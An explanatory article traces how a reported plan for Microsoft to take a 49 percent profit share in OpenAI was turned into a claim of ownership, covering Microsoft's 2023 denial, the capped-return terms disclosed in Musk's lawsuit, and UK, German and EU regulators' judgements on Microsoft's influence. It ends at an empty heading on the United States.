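# The claim that Microsoft owned 49 percent of OpenAI, and Microsoft's denial

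## How OpenAI was set up, and where the 49 percent figure came from

The claim that Microsoft owned 49 percent of OpenAI comes from a single news report, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023), about a deal the two companies were still negotiating. According to the report, Microsoft would get a 49 percent share once it had earned back its investment. Other outlets then repeated the figure as a stake Microsoft already owned.

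OpenAI is the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft, its largest investor, has put more than $13 billion into it. Until October 2025, OpenAI had no ordinary shares from which to calculate an investor's stake. It then converted its business, and Microsoft came out with roughly 27 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Before that, investors held a less familiar kind of interest, which explains a good part of the confusion about how much Microsoft owned.

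### A charity in control of a business

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., or "OpenAI Nonprofit". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody could have bought a part of it. It relied on donations. The founders wrote in December 2015 that donors had committed $1 billion, but contributions from 2016 to 2020 came to about $133.2 million, OpenAI (2025) told a federal court in its defense against a lawsuit by Musk. By OpenAI's account, it was clear by 2017 that donations would not raise enough capital, and in 2018 it decided to create a for-profit subsidiary that could offer investors a return.

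The subsidiary appeared in March 2019 as a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap that OpenAI negotiated with each of them in advance. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to OpenAI Nonprofit.

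The nonprofit's board also kept control of the business. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the business at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision to pay investors.

The nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company through a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, which it wholly owned. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later examined the contracts, and its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes the arrangement under the 2023 agreement. OpenAI GP LLC set the capped-profit company's strategy and ran its daily operations. Investors could vote only on matters that typically protect a financial investor. Microsoft had no right to appoint a director to the business, the managing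 company or the nonprofit. In November 2023, just after the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman as chief executive, Fortune (2023) wrote that neither Microsoft nor any other backer had a say in hiring or firing the CEO.

TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes one more layer in the structure as of September 2025, shortly before the conversion. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and other investors, and was the majority owner of OpenAI Global LLC, the capped-profit company's name by then. Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

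So a claim about who owned "OpenAI" could refer to the charity, which nobody owned, or to a business that the charity controlled and in which Microsoft held an interest. Most articles that repeated the 49 percent figure did not specify which.

### Microsoft's money

Microsoft (2019) announced its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, on 22 July 2019. As part of the deal, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. A Microsoft spokesman told TechTarget at the time that none of the money would come as Azure credits, but in 2023 Semafor described the investment as cash and cloud credits.

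Microsoft invested a second time in March 2021, but neither company disclosed it until January 2023, when both mentioned it in passing. GeekWire, a technology news site that covers Microsoft closely, then found no record of it in PitchBook, a database of private investments. The CMA left the amount out of its published decision for reasons of commercial confidentiality, but it puts the investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023 at $13 billion altogether. Subtracting $1 billion for the first and $10 billion for the third leaves about $2 billion for the second. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), a report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, also gives a total of about $13 billion through early 2023.

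The $10 billion investment of January 2023 came in tranches, a significant portion of it as cloud computing purchases. *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that ten months later only a fraction had been wired to OpenAI. Microsoft invested more in October 2024, but the CMA also withheld that amount. *Microsoft and OpenAI are haggling over the tech giant's stake* (Confino, 2024) put Microsoft's total that month at roughly $13.75 billion.

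### The report of 9 January 2023

The 49 percent figure dates from the third of these investments, when it was still a proposal. Semafor reported on 9 January 2023 that Microsoft had been in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. Other venture firms would also take part, and the deal would value OpenAI at $29 billion, including the new money. Prospective investors had received documents outlining the terms in the preceding weeks, and the target date for closing was the end of 2022. Semafor could not establish whether the companies had finalized the deal, and both declined to comment.

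Under the terms, Microsoft would first receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recouped its investment. After that the deal would "revert to a structure that reflects ownership of OpenAI", with 49 percent for Microsoft, 49 percent for other investors and 2 percent for the nonprofit. Each set of investors would also have a different profit cap. Semafor added that the terms and the amount could change, and that the deal could fall apart.

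Semafor used the words "ownership" and "stake", so careless rewriters did not entirely invent the later claim. Still, the split is hard to read as dividing up a company in the usual sense, because the nonprofit would have ended up with only 2 percent, yet it controlled the entire business through OpenAI GP LLC. Its 2 percent looks much more like a share of the money than of control, and the same is presumably true of Microsoft's 49 percent.

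The price alone does not explain the 49 percent either. In an ordinary share sale, $10 billion at a valuation of $29 billion buys about 34 percent. The other 15 points would have to come from Microsoft's earlier investments or from the bargaining over profits, and Semafor did not explain them. Even the valuation is a little uncertain. Fortune's report the next day, *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023), gave $29 billion as the valuation for a separate sale of shares by OpenAI's employees and other insiders.

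Mathews and Kahn relayed Semafor's terms carefully, crediting Semafor, keeping the conditional ("would have a 49% stake") and noting that Semafor had not said what stake Microsoft controlled until the investment was paid back. That omission is important because even a reader who took "stake" to mean shares could not learn from Semafor's report what Microsoft owned in January 2023.

The second stage was also a long way off. OpenAI would have had to make about $13.3 billion in profit before Microsoft's 75 percent share reached $10 billion. Mathews and Kahn's sources said OpenAI had taken in about $35 million in revenue in 2022 and was losing a lot of money.

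### An announcement without a percentage

The companies confirmed a deal two weeks later, on 23 January. OpenAI (2023) called it a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" and stressed that OpenAI remained a capped-profit company governed by the nonprofit. Microsoft called it the third phase of the partnership, after the investments of 2019 and 2021. Neither company published an exact amount or a percentage, or mentioned the two stages.

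A Microsoft spokesperson told GeekWire that the company had disclosed so little because the deal was not financially material to its business. GeekWire repeated Semafor's terms but added that it was "not clear if those terms held in the final deal". Semafor's own article on the announcement, *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI* (Capelouto, 2023), mentioned the earlier talks about $10 billion but not the 49 percent.

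Bloomberg's reporters had also spoken to people who knew the deal in January 2023, and *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder* (Bass and Nylen, 2023) repeats one person's account that Microsoft had secured almost half of OpenAI's financial returns, up to a cap, rather than buying part of the company. This independent account makes it likely that a figure close to 49 percent survived into the signed contract as a share of returns, but it doesn't support the idea that Microsoft had bought 49 percent of OpenAI.

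### From "would have" to "owns"

News reports began to change the wording almost immediately. On 10 January 2023, Gately (2023), in *Microsoft Reportedly Plans to Invest $10 Billion in OpenAI*, still had the order of events right and used the conditional. Microsoft would get 75 percent of profits until it made its money back, and after that it "would assume a 49% stake in OpenAI". By noon that day, Khan (2023), in *Microsoft to invest another $10 billion in company behind ChatGPT*, had kept the 75 percent stage but wrote that Microsoft "will own 49%" afterwards. This replaced "stake" with "own" and presented a possible outcome of unfinished talks as something that would happen.

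By the end of 2023, the claim had also lost its future tense. Interest in the relationship soared in November, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, and many articles needed a short description of Microsoft's position. On 30 November, The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board* used the present tense: "Microsoft owns 49 percent of the for-profit OpenAI organization". It omitted the recoupment stage, though OpenAI had come nowhere near the profits needed to complete that stage. The article did specify the for-profit business and say that the nonprofit's board controlled it.

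*Does Microsoft own OpenAI?*, which the Indian magazine The Week published nine days later, on 9 December, left out that qualification. A Microsoft spokesman had said the day before that the company owned no portion of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of its profits. The article reported that Microsoft, "OpenAI's biggest financial backer with 49 per cent stake", said that it did not own any portion of the startup. Both statements can be true if "stake" means a share of profits, but not if it means shares in the company. The article did not draw that distinction, so Microsoft seemed to be denying a known fact.

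Journalists had some excuse, because OpenAI itself had called Microsoft an owner. Until December 2023, a chart of the company's structure on its website labeled Microsoft a "minority owner". Windows Central's *OpenAI sneaks out website update, no longer lists Microsoft as minority owner* reported that OpenAI had changed the label to "minority economic interest" without announcing the change or updating the date on that part of the page. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Redefines Relationship With Microsoft On Updated Website* reproduces a 21 December social media post about the change, written about two weeks after Microsoft's denial. Neither company explained the change. Anyone who checked the 49 percent claim against OpenAI's website before that month would have found a label consistent with it, although the label never included a percentage.

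Windows Central's December article also in effect corrected the site's earlier reporting. In January 2023, its article *Microsoft may invest $10 billion into OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT* repeated the terms reported by Semafor and said Microsoft "would then hold a 49% stake". The December article said that Microsoft was reportedly entitled to up to 49 percent of the for-profit arm's profits, and that this was not the same as owning 49 percent.

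Semafor also changed its description. In September 2024 it wrote that Microsoft received capped profits under its agreement with OpenAI, and it treated an ownership stake as a possible result of OpenAI's planned restructuring. Confino reported in October 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had each hired an investment bank to help work out how much equity Microsoft should get for its roughly $13.75 billion. This also suggests that Microsoft did not yet own a stake. If it had already held 49 percent of the shares, the banks would have had a starting figure, and the two companies would have been negotiating how far to move from it.

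The correction went out of date in October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a form that has ordinary shares. Microsoft is now a shareholder. Built In, a technology news and careers site, describes OpenAI as a public benefit corporation but still calls Microsoft's ownership of it a common misconception. It says Microsoft holds "only a minority economic interest, not equity", which was the wording on OpenAI's chart from December 2023.

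## What Microsoft held before October 2025, and whether its denial was accurate

Under the contract it signed in January 2023, Microsoft had a right to 49 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had received about $92 billion. Neither company published those terms. They came out through a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity he had helped to fund, and accused Microsoft of aiding them with its investments. The exhibits and testimony supplied most of the figures missing from the 2023 announcement. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Musk lost the case in May 2026, including his claim against Microsoft.

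### How the profit share worked

*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a court filing in which Musk's lawyers set out the 2023 terms. According to the filing, Microsoft would receive 49 percent of OpenAI's profits and OpenAI Nonprofit 2 percent, the same split Semafor had reported. The lawyers were arguing for one side, but they had obtained the companies' documents, and Bloomberg's source had given a similar figure.

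Each of Microsoft's investments had its own cap on earnings, a multiple of the money it put in. According to the filing, Microsoft could earn up to 20 times the $1 billion it invested in 2019, 6 times the $2 billion from 2021 and 6 times the $10 billion from 2023. The caps were $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, or $92 billion in total.

The same total, $92 billion, appears in a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent to its board in January 2023. Musk's lead trial attorney, Steven Molo, questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about it in court on 11 May 2026. Bloomberg reported the figure as a return that Microsoft had "targeted", and GeekWire called it a projection. The memo's term was "target redemption amount", according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Since the figure equals the three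 caps added together, it looks like the most the contract allowed Microsoft to receive, not an estimate of what Microsoft would earn. Nadella confirmed the number but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

A footnote in the memo also provided for the limit to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. Molo pointed out that this would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years. Four increases would take it to about $191 billion. In the passage that Heath published, Musk's lawyers applied the increase only to the $60 billion cap on the 2023 investment, which would give a total of about $156 billion after four years.

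In July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to Nadella and other executives that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire found her email among more than 200 court documents, which it described as a partial record that Musk's side had selected.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion before the nonprofit received any returns above the caps, Luciano-Adams reported. That total included the nonprofit's own target of $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the nonprofit's contribution of intellectual property. Schizer objected that the yearly increases for investors would reduce what remained for the nonprofit after the $275 billion.

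Who would receive profits first is less certain. Semafor reported that Microsoft would initially take 75 percent of profits, but neither Bloomberg's source nor the passage from Musk's lawyers mentions this stage. The companies may have dropped it before signing, or the shorter accounts may leave it out. The 49 percent share and the cap are well supported, but the 75 percent stage depends on Semafor's report of the draft terms.

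### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI had distributed $40 billion in profits under the terms Semafor reported, with Microsoft having $13 billion to recoup and no other investor paid first. Microsoft would have received 75 percent of the first $17.3 billion, which is $13 billion. It would then have received 49 percent of the remaining $22.7 billion, or about $11.1 billion, for a total of $24.1 billion, about 60 percent of the profits. A flat 49 percent share would have been $19.6 billion.

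The table compares both versions with an ordinary holding of 49 percent of a company's shares. It uses the original $92 billion limit, before any yearly increase.

| Profits distributed | Microsoft, on Semafor's terms | Microsoft, at 49 percent throughout | Owner of 49 percent of ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | No dividend, but still owns the shares |
| $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $4.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
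| $40 billion | $24.1 billion | $19.6 billion | $19.6 billion |
| $400 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion | $196 billion |

Microsoft would have reached its limit, and its right to profits would have ended, once OpenAI had distributed roughly $179 billion on Semafor's terms, or $188 billion at a flat 49 percent. The word "redemption" in the memo fits this reading, because a company redeems an investor's interest by paying the investor off. A shareholder would instead keep a claim on the company's later earnings and on the price if someone bought it.

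Microsoft's position was not much like a lender's either. A lender can demand its money back even if the borrower makes no profit, but Microsoft could have lost everything it put in. According to Schizer, OpenAI could have paid investors their target amounts not only from annual profits but also from a "liquidity" event such as a stock market listing.

### Cloud credits and money not yet paid

Microsoft did not hand over $13 billion in cash. Albergotti reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the 2023 investment by that November. This was both because part of the investment came as Azure credits and because Microsoft was paying the whole sum in tranches, some of which were not yet due. Albergotti's report therefore doesn't establish that credits made up most of the $10 billion. TechRadar made that claim in its headline, *Most of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI has gone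 on cloud*, but acknowledged in the article that the division of the money was unclear.

Credits were worth less to OpenAI than cash because it could spend them only on Microsoft's services. They may also have cost Microsoft less than their face value, since Microsoft bore the cost of supplying the computing, not the price it would charge for it. Cash could also return to Microsoft. According to the CMA, the 2023 contracts required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy their capacity. As early as 2019, Hood expected that Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return on the investment if OpenAI succeeded.

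Nadella testified in court that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. He also said Microsoft had spent significant capital beyond the $13 billion to support OpenAI's development.

Microsoft had committed the $13 billion but had not paid all of it. Its *Form 10-Q*, a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists $13 billion in total funding commitments to OpenAI, of which Microsoft had funded $11.7 billion by 31 December 2025, almost three years after the 2023 deal. The total matches the investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023, so it appears to leave out whatever Microsoft added in October 2024.

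News reports and the CMA nevertheless describe the $13 billion as money that Microsoft "invested". In the worked example, if Microsoft could recoup only the $11.7 billion it had actually paid, the 75 percent stage would have ended after $15.6 billion in profits instead of $17.3 billion.

### The statement of 8 December 2023

Microsoft issued its denial on the day the CMA announced that it was gathering information on whether the partnership threatened competition in the UK. A spokesperson, unnamed in Bass and Nylen's Bloomberg report, said that Microsoft "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was "simply entitled to a share of profit distributions", while the details of the agreement remained confidential. The statement was a comment to the press, not a submission to the CMA, but Bass and Nylen presented it as part of an argument that Microsoft hoped would persuade regulators that a company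 without a traditional stake in OpenAI could not be said to control it.

The headlines changed Microsoft's denial slightly. Bloomberg Law's was *Microsoft's Answer to OpenAI Inquiry: It Doesn't Own a Stake* (2023), and Fortune's reprint said that Microsoft was not a shareholder. Fortune's version is plainly true, because the capped-profit company had no ordinary shares. The spokesperson's phrase, "any portion of OpenAI", is broader, and its accuracy depends partly on which OpenAI entity the spokesperson meant.

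The denial was correct if the spokesperson meant the charity, OpenAI Nonprofit. The CMA found that Microsoft had no membership interest in it, and the judge in Musk's case said that Microsoft had invested in the nonprofit's "for-profit ventures" (FindLaw, 2026). But the dispute was about the business, and hardly anyone had claimed that Microsoft owned 49 percent of the charity, in which it had never invested.

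### What Microsoft could vote on

Microsoft had little formal say in that business. Its votes generally covered the usual investor protections and, according to Fortune (2025), did not extend to management decisions. The CMA noted that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreement, under which it made its largest investment, did not include it. On the day of the denial, Smith said the only change was that Microsoft would now have a non-voting observer on the board. Microsoft gave up that position in July 2024.

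Microsoft's protections as an investor still gave it considerable power. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so none of them could pass without its approval.

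The contracts of 2021 and 2023 replaced that agreement, and the 85 percent calculation may not have carried over, but Microsoft kept some approval right. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified that the company's rights covered the conversion of OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation. He also testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights". GeekWire quotes this remark next to the fact that Microsoft had no board seat. If Wetter was speaking about the board, his two answers are compatible.

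The CMA's published decision redacts one further right Microsoft held under the 2023 agreement. The CMA also wrote that Microsoft may have used one of its investor protections during talks on restructuring OpenAI, in a way consistent with a high degree of influence.

None of this directly contradicts the denial. Banks often have a veto over major changes at companies they lend to without owning them. But it does make "simply entitled to a share of profit distributions" a poor description of the relationship, even before Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. Microsoft also had an exclusive license to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and the two companies shared revenue from its commercial use. According to Musk's lawyers, the 2023 agreement allowed Microsoft to place up to 20 of its employees inside OpenAI.

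### Whether Microsoft owned part of the business

The legal form of the investment is a more serious problem for the denial. Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft received a "convertible limited partnership interest" in 2019. Limited partners are part-owners of a partnership. By 2023 the business had become a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members under US law. The CMA describes Microsoft as a party to the 2023 LLC agreement and the investors' votes as "members' voting rights".

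On this evidence, Microsoft did own an interest in the for-profit business. The interest was capped, carried few votes and was not a fixed percentage of the whole company, so it was far from a 49 percent shareholding. Microsoft still owned part of OpenAI, as lawyers would say someone owns part of a partnership or an LLC. OpenAI's website therefore had a defensible basis for calling Microsoft a "minority owner", as it did until that same month.

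Microsoft used similar language in its report for the last quarter of 2025. It wrote that OpenAI's conversion that October had caused "a decrease in our proportionate ownership of OpenAI", which implies that Microsoft already owned part of OpenAI. The accounting note gives no earlier percentage. The nearest published figure is the 32.5 percent that the companies had provisionally agreed the month before the conversion.

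Microsoft also recorded a "dilution gain" from the conversion. Such gains arise under the equity method, under which an investor with significant influence over a company books its share of that company's profits and losses. When the company raises money at a high enough price, the investor's percentage falls but the value of its stake rises, and the investor records the increase as a gain. The entry therefore indicates that Microsoft was already using the equity method for OpenAI before October 2025.

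Accountants apply the method to ownership interests, including interests in partnerships and LLCs, not to a mere contractual right to receive payments. It requires neither a majority of votes nor control, so it doesn't support the 49 percent claim. The accounts also date from two years after the denial, and Microsoft had invested again in between. The 2023 LLC agreement is better evidence of what Microsoft owned on 8 December 2023.

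## How competition regulators judged Microsoft's control of OpenAI

Competition regulators in the UK, Germany and the European Union examined Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, but none reviewed the partnership as a merger. The UK and German regulators concluded that Microsoft had gained real influence well before the 49 percent figure appeared. The UK's CMA could not act because Microsoft had acquired that influence too long ago, and the German cartel office could not act because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany at the time.

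The percentage hardly mattered to any of the regulators. A merger regulator wants to know who can decide what a company does in its markets, and a percentage is a poor guide to that. Microsoft's 49 percent was a share of profits that carried few votes, and even a supplier that owns no shares can strongly influence a customer that has no alternative supplier. Microsoft's denial that it owned any part of OpenAI therefore did not settle whether it controlled the company.

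### Levels of control in UK law

The CMA can review only deals that have created a "relevant merger situation". In its call for comments on the partnership, the CMA listed three conditions for this. One company must have gained control over another, or a higher level of control than it had before. The target must have UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies must together account for at least a quarter of the supply of some product or service. The CMA must also normally act within four months of the deal being completed and made public.

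UK law recognizes three levels of control over a company. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect the company's policy (its strategic direction and commercial goals), for example by vetoing a proposal. Next is de facto control, the ability to decide policy without holding a majority of votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which means outright voting control.

A move from one level of control to the next counts as a new merger, so an investor who has had material influence for years can still trigger a review by acquiring de facto control. The CMA acknowledges that there is no "bright line" between the two. It looks at the whole relationship, including votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts. In an earlier case involving Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral, it also said that commitments to buy computing power could be a source of control if they make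 the developer dependent on its partner.

### Why the CMA opened a case

The CMA had already decided twice not to investigate the partnership. It did not investigate Microsoft's first investment in 2019 because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023, Microsoft sent the regulator a briefing note about the new agreements, the $10 billion deal that gave rise to the 49 percent claim. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it believed that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since July 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed its level of control.

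The regulator reconsidered after the events of November 2023. On 17 November, OpenAI Nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as directors. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab. On 20 November, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The next morning, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone who wanted to join. That evening, OpenAI's management announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change.

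If Microsoft could bring back a chief executive whom the board had fired, it might also be able to decide OpenAI's policy. The CMA thought there was a reasonable chance that Microsoft's influence had risen to de facto control, and on 8 December it asked for comments.

By then Microsoft had also obtained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board. *Microsoft's answer to OpenAI inquiry* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reported that its executives had argued over whether to take a seat. Some feared that even an observer would attract regulators, but Microsoft took the seat to monitor its investment more closely. OpenAI said the observer would have no governing authority or control over its operations.

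### What the two companies told the CMA

In May 2024 Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019, but denied having de facto control. It later pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Apple as evidence of independence.

The admission did Microsoft little harm because the time limit for reviewing influence acquired in 2019 had long passed. The CMA could act only if it found a stronger form of control. If Microsoft had first gained material influence in November 2023, that could have counted as a new merger.

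OpenAI at first went further than Microsoft and told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over OpenAI. It stressed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products.

On 23 September 2024 OpenAI took a different position, describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. The CMA's published decision redacts the five inputs and most of the detail. OpenAI added that it still wanted to honor the bargain Microsoft had struck when it first invested.

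OpenAI had a motive for this change, because a regulator worried about Microsoft's power could have helped it in negotiations with Microsoft. OpenAI was planning to restructure, and the two companies were negotiating over Microsoft's consent and future stake. In October 2024 OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in those talks to gain more influence. The CMA did not have to rely on OpenAI's account, because it also had internal documents from both companies.

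### Investment and the boardroom

Microsoft's contracts gave it few rights over how OpenAI was run, but internal documents showed it had more influence than those rights suggested. Microsoft's managers were in regular contact with OpenAI's, and the CMA found instances where Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

That influence weakened during the inquiry. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, and the nonprofit's board grew from four members in December 2023 to ten by January 2025, most of them independent. OpenAI could also now raise large sums elsewhere. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, as well as Microsoft. It also arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks.

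The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the November 2023 crisis. The board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft. It did not consult Microsoft and told it of the decision less than an hour before the announcement. Over the following days, Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other OpenAI executives and had very little direct contact with the directors. Altman asked for Microsoft's views on the new board, but they were not decisive.

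The CMA also wrote that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. The job offers made the staff's threat to resign much more credible, since hundreds of people had somewhere to go together. But Microsoft and the staff needed each other equally, and OpenAI's own executives and employees had organized the petition. In December 2023, the Los Angeles Times similarly described Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as playing a key role in reversing Altman's removal, but "along with other investors".

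### Computing power

Microsoft's strongest influence over OpenAI may have come from its cloud. For years Microsoft was the only supplier of the computing power OpenAI needed to train and run its models, and OpenAI's needs were growing rapidly. According to the CMA, Microsoft could use its control over this supply to put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. The published text omits the details of this conduct.

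On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced looser terms. It would have the first chance to supply any new computing capacity, and OpenAI could buy from others whatever Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. This made possible Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centers.

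Even after the change, Microsoft remained the exclusive host for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. The CMA found that Microsoft could still use computing power to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

### Intellectual property and deals with others

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology came with restrictions on how OpenAI could sell it. Early in the inquiry, both companies described to the CMA the clauses that required consent. The regulator then found "numerous instances" in their internal documents that seem to contradict that description, although the redactions make it hard to be sure.

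In one partly legible example from early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another software company, whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's API by itself. But when Apple asked about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal.

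There was also evidence that OpenAI competed with Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft pointed out that ChatGPT Enterprise, launched in August 2023, was aimed at Microsoft's own business customers. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would work with files in Google Drive as well as in Microsoft's OneDrive. Microsoft had an interest in supplying these examples, but OpenAI had launched the products publicly.

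### What the CMA decided, and what it left open

On 5 March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not set OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's influence had not risen to de facto control, so it had no power to review the partnership. It published the full decision on 15 April.

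The finding was about the partnership "in its current form", and the CMA said it rested particularly on recent changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing. The finding is weaker evidence about Microsoft's control in 2023, when OpenAI depended on Microsoft for most of its money and all of its cloud services. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?*, an analysis by a London law firm, suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation, in which case the CMA got some of what it might have wanted despite lacking jurisdiction.

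The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had worried that Microsoft could restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, especially in cloud computing and office software, where Microsoft was already strong. It did not decide whether these concerns were justified, because it found no merger to review. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, wrote that nobody should read the decision as "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

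Some critics said the outcome was political. In January 2025 the government had removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his response to its call for ideas on economic growth. It had made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, interim chair. Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a digital rights group, told the BBC that the CMA had sat on the case for over a year and then closed it within weeks of Gurr's arrival. She called it a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

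Bamford said the delay occurred because the relationship had kept changing. The full decision supports him, since the new cloud terms also date from January 2025. The CMA had also reached similar decisions on other AI partnerships in 2024, while Bokkerink was still chair. But the government told the CMA in February 2025 to favor growth and investment, and outsiders can't judge how close the case was because of the redactions. Macfarlanes thought the facts supported the decision, but noted that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review.

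The CMA's formal merger inquiry lasted one day. Its public case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), gives 4 March 2025 as the launch date. In the previous 15 months, the CMA did only preliminary work on whether there was a merger to investigate.

### Germany: influence, but too little business

Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, had reached a similar view of Microsoft's influence much earlier. It decided the case on 23 September 2023, according to its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023), and announced the decision two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The events that led the CMA to open its case therefore did not influence the German decision.

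German merger law requires only "material competitive influence", not control. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* states that Microsoft gained such influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. But the companies had to notify the deal only if OpenAI also had substantial activities in Germany, which it did not have until 2023. Microsoft already had that influence by then, and the Bundeskartellamt found that the January 2023 agreement had not increased it.

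By late 2023, OpenAI's lack of substantial business in Germany was no longer the obstacle to a review. Microsoft would have had a new duty to notify only if it increased its influence over OpenAI, and Andreas Mundt, the president of Germany's competition office, said the office would look again if that happened. The Los Angeles Times left this out when it reported that Germany held off only because OpenAI lacked substantial business there.

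### The European Commission: no lasting control

The European Commission could apply EU merger rules only if Microsoft had gained lasting control of OpenAI. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024) explain control as the ability to exercise "decisive influence". ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI ‘partnership’ merger inquiry* (2024), from a group of civil society organizations, argued that the investment gave Microsoft "significant influence", which might have been enough in Germany but did not meet the EU's test.

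Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced on 28 June 2024 that the Commission had concluded Microsoft had not acquired "control on a lasting basis" over OpenAI, which she said was the key question. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted her in an article that also repeated the claim that Microsoft would eventually take a 49 percent stake in OpenAI.

Vestager (2024), in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, gave a fuller explanation that September. The companies had never formally notified regulators of the partnership, but her officials had been examining it since before Altman's dismissal. They decided that "Microsoft does not control OpenAI". She said that as long as OpenAI stayed independent and could choose other partners, Microsoft's investments did not change the market's structure enough to justify a merger review.

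Because of that condition, the Commission kept asking about exclusivity after it had dropped the merger question. The Dayton Daily News reported that the Commission sent another request for information about the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, this time under the rules against abuse of a dominant position. It also questioned Microsoft's rivals about the exclusivity clauses, according to Fortune (2024).

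### The United States: no notification and no verdict

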